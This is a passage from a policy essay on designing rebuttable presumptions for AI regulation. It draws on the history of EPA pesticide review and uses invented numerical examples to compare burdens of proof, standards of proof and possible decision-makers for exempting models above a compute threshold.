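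The manufacturers kept selling in the meantime. The EPA issued its notice against Captan, a fungicide suspected of causing cancer, in August 1980 and had still not made a final decision when Gasior wrote. The decision was hard because the agency estimated that farmers would lose a quarter of the oat and wheat crops without Captan, but the years of delay favoured the manufacturer.

Under the pesticide rule, manufacturers had the burden of persuasion, but the public bore the consequences of delay. Under the AI Act, the developer bears the consequences of delay as well as the burden of persuasion. If a drafter copied only the pesticide rule's burden and let developers operate freely until the regulator decided, every developer would have a reason to file a long rebuttal and answer letters slowly.

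#### Why it was so slow

The EPA was short of staff. GAO's approximate figures show the budget for these reviews falling from $13.4 million in 1980 to $5.8 million in 1985, and the staff from about 113 to 48. From 1981 to 1984, agency officials also met manufacturers privately instead of opening formal proceedings.

The basic fact was also hard to prove. The agency could not presume that a pesticide was dangerous until it had a valid study showing one of the triggers, and many pesticides had no studies. Gasior cites a National Research Council finding that a complete assessment of health hazards was possible for only 10% of pesticides, and that 38% had no toxicity data at all. A manufacturer that had tested nothing was therefore safer from the presumption than one that had tested thoroughly. Training compute has an advantage as a basic fact because every developer has a figure for it, so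 a developer cannot avoid the presumption by not testing.

Even then, the EPA sometimes acted as if it had to persuade the manufacturer. In 1985 it proposed ending the use of daminozide on food. The chemical, sold as Alar, kept apples red and firm. The agency's scientific advisers criticised the animal studies behind the proposal, so it withdrew the proposal and ordered more tests. Alar was still on sale in 1986. If the manufacturer really had to prove safety, weak studies on both sides should have counted against the manufacturer.

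#### What replaced it

In 1985 the EPA rewrote the procedure and renamed it "Special Review", which GAO says was meant to make it more efficient. Whoever wanted the registration still bore the burden under the new rule (J. J. Keller, *Subpart A General Provisions*), but the agency no longer had to act when a trigger was met. It "may" conduct a review if a pesticide might pose a serious risk, and it may consider how large the risk is and how many people face it. After a legal settlement, the agency also had to keep a public file on each case.

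So the EPA dropped the automatic presumption and kept the burden of persuasion, but the process didn't get faster. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, found that Special Reviews took years and sometimes more than a decade. If the agency then decided to cancel a registration, the manufacturer could demand a formal hearing, and those hearings had averaged more than 1,000 days.

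A regulator is still the natural choice to decide most AI rebuttals. It sees filings from many developers, so it can compare their models, and with the right powers it can order a test that a developer left out. The pesticide record suggests that putting the burden on the company is not enough if the regulator lacks staff, deadlines and control over what happens while it decides.

### A court decides

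A court can review a regulator's decision, as the EU courts do, or decide for itself whether a model has a dangerous capability when a regulator seeks a penalty or an injured person seeks compensation.

In the second kind of case, each side presents its evidence and challenges the other's. An American claimant can obtain the developer's documents and question the people who ran its tests under oath, which is the best available way to expose a selective report. A developer that filed only four of 20 benchmarks would have to explain why it left out the other 16 to an opposing lawyer who had read its emails. The judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents, so a court may learn more than a regulator that relies on voluntary filings.

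But the court can act only if someone knows they have a claim and sues. If an attacker uses AI to empty someone's bank account, the victim may never find out which model the attacker used. After a catastrophe, the developer may not be able to pay the damages. Between the model's release and the judgment, the court doesn't restrain the developer unless the claimant wins a preliminary injunction. The presumption can help her get one, because the US Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage follow those at trial. Under Morgan's rule, a claimant who has proved the compute figure could therefore make the developer show at that stage that its model is probably weak, though she would still have to prove the rest of her case.

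When the decision is left to a court, the developer's own view of its model prevails unless somebody sues, which is effectively self-certification. In a lawsuit, a developer that offers no evidence loses on the presumed fact.

Courts are also slow. ByteDance's case was still on appeal more than three years after the Commission designated the company. Several generations of AI models come out in that time. A judgment about a three-year-old model can still compensate a victim or punish a false claim, but it comes too late to determine which safeguards the model had.

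Courts have been more useful for pushing an inactive regulator to act. The DDT case began when the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked the Department of Agriculture to cancel every registration for the chemical and the department refused. The judges told the government when it had to open proceedings and who had the burden of persuasion, without deciding whether DDT was safe.

American judges mostly leave the science to the agency if it explains its decision. When the EPA suspended most uses of the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane, the court accepted evidence from animal studies because respectable scientists supported it, although human studies were inconclusive. In an earlier case about aldrin and dieldrin, the court sent the decision back because the agency had listed the pesticides' uses without properly discussing their benefits. The National Academies concluded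 that the EPA's discretion was practically unreviewable as long as its risk analysis had respectable scientific support. An AI statute that relies on courts to correct a weak regulator should therefore let outsiders sue when the regulator fails to decide, which judges handle well. Suits over how a benchmark was scored would probably be less effective.

### Outside auditors

A legislature could also let a private auditor decide. The auditor would test the developer's model, and a certificate would release the developer from its duties. Auditors can pay higher salaries than governments can, and a firm that has tested 50 models will be better at testing than an official who is testing her first. California considered giving certificates legal weight in SB 813 but settled for treating audits as evidence.

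The main weakness is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement failed badly in the pesticide program. Industrial BioTest Laboratories was an independent laboratory that ran safety studies for many manufacturers, and the EPA estimated that it did 35% to 40% of all toxicology tests in the United States. In 1976 an FDA scientist discovered by chance that the laboratory had been submitting falsified results. The EPA eventually judged 90% of its studies invalid. They had supported the registration of more than 200 pesticides.

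What followed matters even more for the burden of persuasion. According to Gasior, the EPA took the view that it could not cancel those registrations merely because the data behind them were false. It needed evidence that the pesticides did harm, and invalid studies could not supply it. The manufacturers lost their proof of safety and kept their products. Under a properly written Morgan rule, the opposite would happen: once the evidence collapses, the presumption returns. A statute should provide for this directly:

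> A certificate has no effect from the day the regulator finds that the evidence supporting it was materially false or incomplete. The presumption then applies again until the developer rebuts it with new evidence.

Even without fraud, a developer can get a strong model wrongly passed by trying several honest auditors. If each auditor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing the model, and the developer may go to three and use the best result, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The regulator can prevent this by assigning the auditor, collecting the fee itself and requiring auditors to report refusals as well as certificates. It should also repeat a few tests each year without warning.

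Experts can advise a regulator without making the decision. From 1975, the EPA had to send a proposed pesticide cancellation to a panel of seven scientists and publish their comments. Such a panel can slow a regulator down, as the Alar case shows, but a court can compare the panel's published comments with the regulator's reasons. Article 52 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission to consult anyone before it rules on a rebuttal.

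### Which pairings bind

In this table, a presumption binds if the developer of a strong model can't escape the duties by choosing its own evidence, auditor or timing.

| Who decides | Developer only has to produce evidence | Developer has to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with no duty to file | Does not bind | Does not bind, except on a developer that judges itself honestly |
| The developer, with full filing and penalties | Hardly binds, since one adequate report makes the claim valid | Binds partly, if officials read the filings and the developer keeps the burden when they challenge it |
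| A regulator, with duties in force while it decides | Binds until an adequate report arrives, then only if the regulator can prove capability | Binds, even if the evidence is balanced or the regulator is slow |
| A regulator, with duties suspended while it decides | Hardly binds, since the developer gains from both delay and a tie | Binds only after the decision, which took years for pesticides |
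| A court, after someone sues | Binds only if the claimant can prove capability | Binds in the cases that reach judgment |
| An auditor whom the developer chooses | Does not bind | Binds weakly, because the developer can try several |
| An auditor whom the regulator assigns, with duties in force until it decides | Binds until an adequate report arrives, then only if the audit shows capability | Binds, if the regulator can overrule a bad certificate |

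## Testing a draft rule with numbers

After choosing a burden, a standard, the evidence and a decision-maker, a drafter can test the combination by applying it to an imaginary group of models and counting the mistakes. All figures in the example below are invented and are not estimates of how many real models are dangerous or how accurate real tests are.

Suppose 100 models have passed the compute threshold. Seventy have the high-impact capabilities that the law presumes, and 30 are weak models that lack them. The tribunal sees one honest test result for each model, which is low, middle or high.

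| Test result | Capable models | Weak models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 (10%) | 18 (60%) | 25 |
| Middle | 21 (30%) | 9 (30%) | 30 |
| High | 42 (60%) | 3 (10%) | 45 |

A low result is six times as common among weak models as among capable ones, and the reverse is true of a high result. A middle result is equally common in both groups, so the tribunal can't use it to tell them apart. In this example, every developer also files enough evidence to meet a burden of production, so the tribunal has to weigh the evidence in all 100 cases.

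### If the tribunal gives compute no weight

A tribunal that ignores the compute figure starts by treating each model as equally likely to be capable or weak. The probability that the model is weak then rises to about 86% after a low result, falls to about 14% after a high result, and stays at 50%, or equipoise, after a middle result.

| Rule | Models exempted | Capable models wrongly exempted | Weak models wrongly kept in |
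|---|---|---|---|
| Thayer's rule | 55 | 28 | 3 |
| Morgan's rule, preponderance | 25 | 7 | 12 |
| Morgan's rule, 90% standard | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Thayer's rule and Morgan's rule at preponderance differ only on the 30 models with middle results, 21 of which are capable. Exact ties make up 30% of the cases here because the test is crude, whereas Justice Barrett expected them to be rare in cases like Goldman Sachs.

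No developer can meet the 90% standard, because even a low test result leaves the tribunal only 86% confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A developer therefore loses even when its model is weak and the test shows it. With only one test of this quality, the presumption is conclusive in practice, even if the statute calls it rebuttable.

### If compute counts as evidence

A tribunal that knows that 70% of the models above the threshold are capable has good reason to start from a 70% probability that a given model is capable, rather than 50%. A low result then makes the model 72% likely to be weak (18 of the 25 models with that result are). A middle result leaves it 70% likely to be capable, so the regulator can now win those cases even when it bears the burden of persuasion. Thayer's rule and Morgan's rule at preponderance therefore exempt the same 25 models, those with low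 results.

Counting the starting percentage also reduces mistakes, from a total of 31 to 19 under Thayer's rule. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, shows the same effect with a batch of computer chips that came from one of two machines. The worse machine makes twice as many batches, but only 50% of its chips work, compared with 60% of the better machine's. The task is to identify which machine made the batch by testing 100 chips. A rule that took the number of batches into account was wrong 14% of the time, while two rules that ignored it were wrong 15% and 16% of the time.

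Some lawyers dislike this kind of evidence because it describes other people's conduct. In a well-known hypothetical, a bus runs a woman down, and her only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it operates 80% of the buses in town. Many people feel she should lose. The developer of a weak model could similarly object that it shouldn't lose because other developers' models are strong.

Kaye answers that the woman could probably have found better evidence easily, so not producing any counts against her. If she had a good excuse, it is much less clear that she should lose. By the same reasoning, a regulator that can test the model but doesn't should get little help from the compute figure. A regulator without access to the model has an excuse, especially if the developer has the test results.

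Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes a stronger argument about decisions that permit or prohibit future conduct, such as licences and merger approvals. He compares them to medical treatment, where a sensible doctor considers how common a disease is when interpreting a test, because ignoring this can lead to a badly wrong result in either direction. An exemption from AI duties is a decision of this kind, so a tribunal should count the compute figure unless the regulator has neglected better evidence.

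But the percentage has to be current. Suppose that, as more ordinary models pass the threshold, the share of capable ones falls to 15%, so 100 such models include 15 capable ones and 85 weak ones. If a tribunal used the same test and applied Morgan's rule at preponderance but still started from 70%, it would wrongly keep 34 weak models in the regulated class. If it started from 15%, it would wrongly keep about nine, but it would wrongly exempt about six capable models instead of one or two.

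Counting compute can also make a presumption impossible to rebut. Suppose the statute requires the developer to show a 75% probability that its model is weak. A low result meets that standard if the tribunal ignores compute (86%) but not if it counts compute (72%). A drafter who chose 75% based on the 86% figure would unintentionally make the presumption conclusive.

### If the developer chooses which result to file

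So far each developer has run one test and filed the result. Suppose instead that each may run two tests and file only the lower result, which the tribunal treats as the only one. Under Thayer's rule, one low or middle result is enough to rebut the presumption. A capable model gets a high result 60% of the time, so the chance of two high results is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The other 64% of capable models, about 45 of the 70, escape.

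The next table compares this with a rule that makes the developer file both results. The tribunal again gives compute no weight.

| Tests and filing | Thayer: wrongly exempted | Thayer: wrongly kept in | Morgan: wrongly exempted | Morgan: wrongly kept in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 28 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Two tests, lower result filed | 45 | Fewer than 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Two tests, both results filed | 20 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

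The developers run the same tests in the last two rows. With selective filing, the extra test results in 17 more capable models being exempted under Thayer's rule than a single test does. With full filing, it catches eight more. Selective filing does less damage under Morgan's rule, but it still nearly doubles the number of wrong exemptions. A duty to file every result therefore helps more under Thayer's rule than under Morgan's, but it is worth having under both.

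A second test can also make it possible to meet the 90% standard. Two low results make it 97% likely that the model is weak if the tribunal ignores compute, and 94% likely if it considers compute. The rule would then exempt about 11 weak models and, on average, fewer than one capable model. So a legislature that finds its presumption irrebuttable can ask for more evidence instead of lowering the standard, provided developers can afford to produce it.

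These figures assume that the two tests are independent. If a bad prompt spoils both in the same way, as can easily happen in capability testing, the second result adds almost no evidence.

### Choosing the standard from the costs

Under the earlier formula, the tribunal should exempt a model only if the probability that it is weak is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*), where *D* is the harm from exempting a model that is not weak and *H* is the harm from refusing to exempt a weak model.

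Versions of this formula have appeared in the legal literature since John Kaplan's work in the 1960s. As MIT OpenCourseWare presents his version, a court should convict if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) derives a threshold of about 91% for murder by assuming that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. A legislature that considered a wrong exemption ten times as bad as a wrong retention would get the same threshold for AI models.

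The formula can be checked against the three outcomes from the single test. Multiplying the number of mistakes by their costs gives these totals:

- Thayer's rule: 28*D* + 3*H*
- Morgan's rule at preponderance: 7*D* + 12*H*
- Morgan's rule at 90%: 30*H*

Thayer's rule costs less than Morgan's at preponderance if 28*D* + 3*H* is less than 7*D* + 12*H*. That simplifies to 21*D* < 9*H*, so *D*/*H* has to be below 9/21, or about 0.43. Morgan's rule at preponderance costs less than the 90% standard if 7*D* is less than 18*H*, so *D*/*H* has to be below about 2.6. With *H* set at 1, the totals look like this:

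| Cost of a wrong exemption (*D*) | Thayer's rule | Morgan's rule, preponderance | Morgan's rule, 90% | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 13.75 | 30 | Thayer's rule |
| 1 | 31 | 19 | 30 | Morgan's rule, preponderance |
| 3 | 87 | 33 | 30 | Morgan's rule, 90% |
| 10 | 283 | 82 | 30 | Morgan's rule, 90% |

On these numbers, Thayer's rule does the least harm only if the legislature considers over-regulation more than twice as bad as exempting a capable model. Few legislatures that presume danger will think that. This result also assumes that the tribunal ignores compute. If the tribunal counts compute as evidence, Thayer's rule exempts the same models as Morgan's rule with a preponderance standard, and so does the same harm.

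The break-even ratios match the probabilities from the tribunal that counts compute. After a middle result, there is a 30% chance that the model is weak, and the formula gives a standard of 30% when *D*/*H* is 0.43. After a low result, the chance is 72%, and the formula gives a standard of 72% when *D*/*H* is about 2.6. Any standard between 30% and 72% therefore produces the same 25 exemptions, so with this test it makes no difference whether a "high degree of plausibility" means 45% or 65%.

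If wrongly exempting a model is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it covered, no single test result justifies an exemption, and a legislature that can get no better evidence should enact a conclusive rule that covers every model. If it can require two independent tests, exempting the models with low results on both is worthwhile until a wrong exemption is about 15 times as bad as wrongly keeping a model covered.

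### What to count in the costs

*D* should be the cost of a catastrophe minus the benefit users still receive, not the full cost. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, shows why with an imaginary drug against nausea that may cause birth defects. The drug is worth $300 million to its users, and the birth defects would cost $1 billion. Wrongly banning the drug costs $300 million. Wrongly leaving it on the market costs $700 million, because its users still get the benefit. Page concludes that a court should act against the drug if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.3, the benefit divided by the harm.

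Regulating an AI model usually stops short of banning it, so *D* should include only the harm that the duties would prevent, minus the cost of meeting them. Suppose an unregulated capable model would cause €400 million of expected harm, and duties costing €10 million to meet would prevent a tenth of it. Wrongly exempting the model loses €40 million of protection but saves €10 million, so *D* is €30 million. *H* is €10 million, and the right standard is 75%. A drafter who used the whole €400 million for *D* would get about 98%, and would deny exemptions in order to prevent harm that the duties can't prevent.

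This way of counting also answers an objection to the formula. Günther reports that several critics, including Laurence Tribe, attacked Kaplan for counting the costs of wrong decisions and ignoring differences between right ones. Günther replies with a theory of just punishment under which all right decisions are equally good. A regulator doesn't need that theory if *D* and *H* each measure the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same model, because the calculation then already includes the value of the right decision.

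The rule whose mistakes do the least total harm may not make the fewest mistakes. Page imagines 1,000 cases like that of the drug. In 300 the evidence is weak and the chance of harm is 10%, in 500 it is suggestive and the chance is 40%, and in 200 it is strong and the chance is 80%. Banning every drug with a chance of harm above 30% covers the last two groups, which produces 340 needless bans and misses 30 harmful drugs. Page uses these figures to show that the two kinds of mistake need not be equally common.

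He does not compare the result with that of a preponderance standard, but his figures make the comparison possible. Under a preponderance standard, the regulator would act only on strong evidence. It would ban 40 drugs needlessly and miss 230 harmful ones, making 270 mistakes instead of 370. But if each case has the costs of the original drug, the 270 mistakes would cost $173 billion and the 370 would cost $123 billion. A regulator with a low error rate may therefore have chosen the wrong standard.

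Kaplow objects to the preponderance rule because it leaves out harm and benefit. He points out that an examiner should be more certain of a driver's safety before licensing her to carry hazardous cargo than before giving her an ordinary licence. For AI, this suggests that the standard of proof for an exemption should depend on the duty being lifted. A developer might need only a preponderance of the evidence to be exempted from filing an annual report, but have to meet a 90% standard to be exempted from security rules that protect the model's weights from theft.

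The main practical difficulty is the lack of agreed figures. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for AI regulation has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. But the formula depends only on how harmful one kind of error is relative to the other, so legislators don't have to agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do. They can decide how many weak models they would keep in the regulated class to avoid exempting one capable model. If the answer is nine, the standard is 90%.

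### What the example leaves out

The 100 models are all above the threshold, but some dangerous models may be below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, although its training took only about 10^24 FLOP. Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes four ways to gain capability while using less training compute: extensive fine-tuning, reusing an existing model (for instance, by training a new model on its outputs), expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. If nobody can rebut the presumption, developers have another reason to try these methods.

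The example also holds the behaviour of developers and regulators fixed, although both react to the rule. Kaplow notes that the chance of a refusal affects investment long before anyone applies for permission, and that the standard of proof affects how much evidence the parties produce. Developers of weak models will stop paying for tests if the rule exempts nobody, and a regulator may stop examining the filings if it exempts nearly everybody. Either response would change the numbers in the first table.

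The example also treats every wrong exemption as equally harmful, but a capable model that scores low may be less dangerous than one that scores high, which would make *D* smaller for the models most likely to be exempted. It leaves out the cost of testing and the delay before a decision. If a weak model is exempted only after two years, its developer has already suffered most of the harm of a wrong retention.

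Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, objects that lawyers have greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics, both for deciding cases and for designing procedures, and that it conflicts with other important values. The objection has some force for a hearing about one developer, where a tribunal that announces a 72% probability may seem more certain than it is. It has less force for a drafter, who isn't judging anyone yet and will make some trade-off between the two mistakes with or without the numbers. The accuracy of the result depends on the drafter's guesses, so a drafter should repeat the calculation with a better test, a worse test and a different share of capable models. If a small change makes a binding presumption ineffective, the draft needs another safeguard.

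### Signs that a rule is hollow or irrebuttable

A presumption is probably hollow if any of these is true:

- Capable models often get the result that the rule accepts as a rebuttal. In the example, 40% of them get a low or middle result on the first try.
- The developer may run tests that it doesn't have to report.
- The regulator has to prove capability but can't test the model. The 42 capable models with high results stay in the regulated class only because the tribunal sees those results.
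- The duties stop when the developer files, and nobody has to decide by a fixed date.

It is probably irrebuttable if any of these is true:

- The best result that a weak model can realistically get does not meet the standard.
- The result meets the standard only if the tribunal ignores compute, and the rule tells the tribunal to count it.
- The developer has to disprove something wider than the presumed fact. The AI Act invites this problem by presuming high-impact capabilities and asking about systemic risk, which, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) complains, it defines quite separately.
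- Many developers have filed and none has won. If a quarter of filings deserved to succeed, 20 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. But the refusals may be correct if only developers of strong models have filed, so somebody should read the files before drawing the conclusion.

If a rule requires 90% certainty but lets developers certify themselves, the presumption can be impossible for careful developers to rebut, even though careless ones can rebut it without adequate evidence.

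### A checklist for the draft clause

1. Define how to count training compute, and make the fact that the developer may disprove the same as the presumed fact.
2. State who must produce evidence, who must persuade, and who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.
3. Ask the legislators how many wrong retentions they would accept to avoid one wrong exemption, and set the standard of proof from the answer.
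4. State whether the decision-maker may treat the compute figure as evidence of capability. If so, require a current estimate of how many models above the threshold are capable.
5. List the tests, require independent repeats, and make the developer file every result.
6. Work out what a typical weak model and a typical capable model would score on those tests. The weak one should usually be able to get out, and the capable one should usually not.
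7. Name the decision-maker, give it access to the model, set a deadline, and state which duties apply in the meantime.
8. Set a date for repeating the calculation, and let a developer file again when the result changes.
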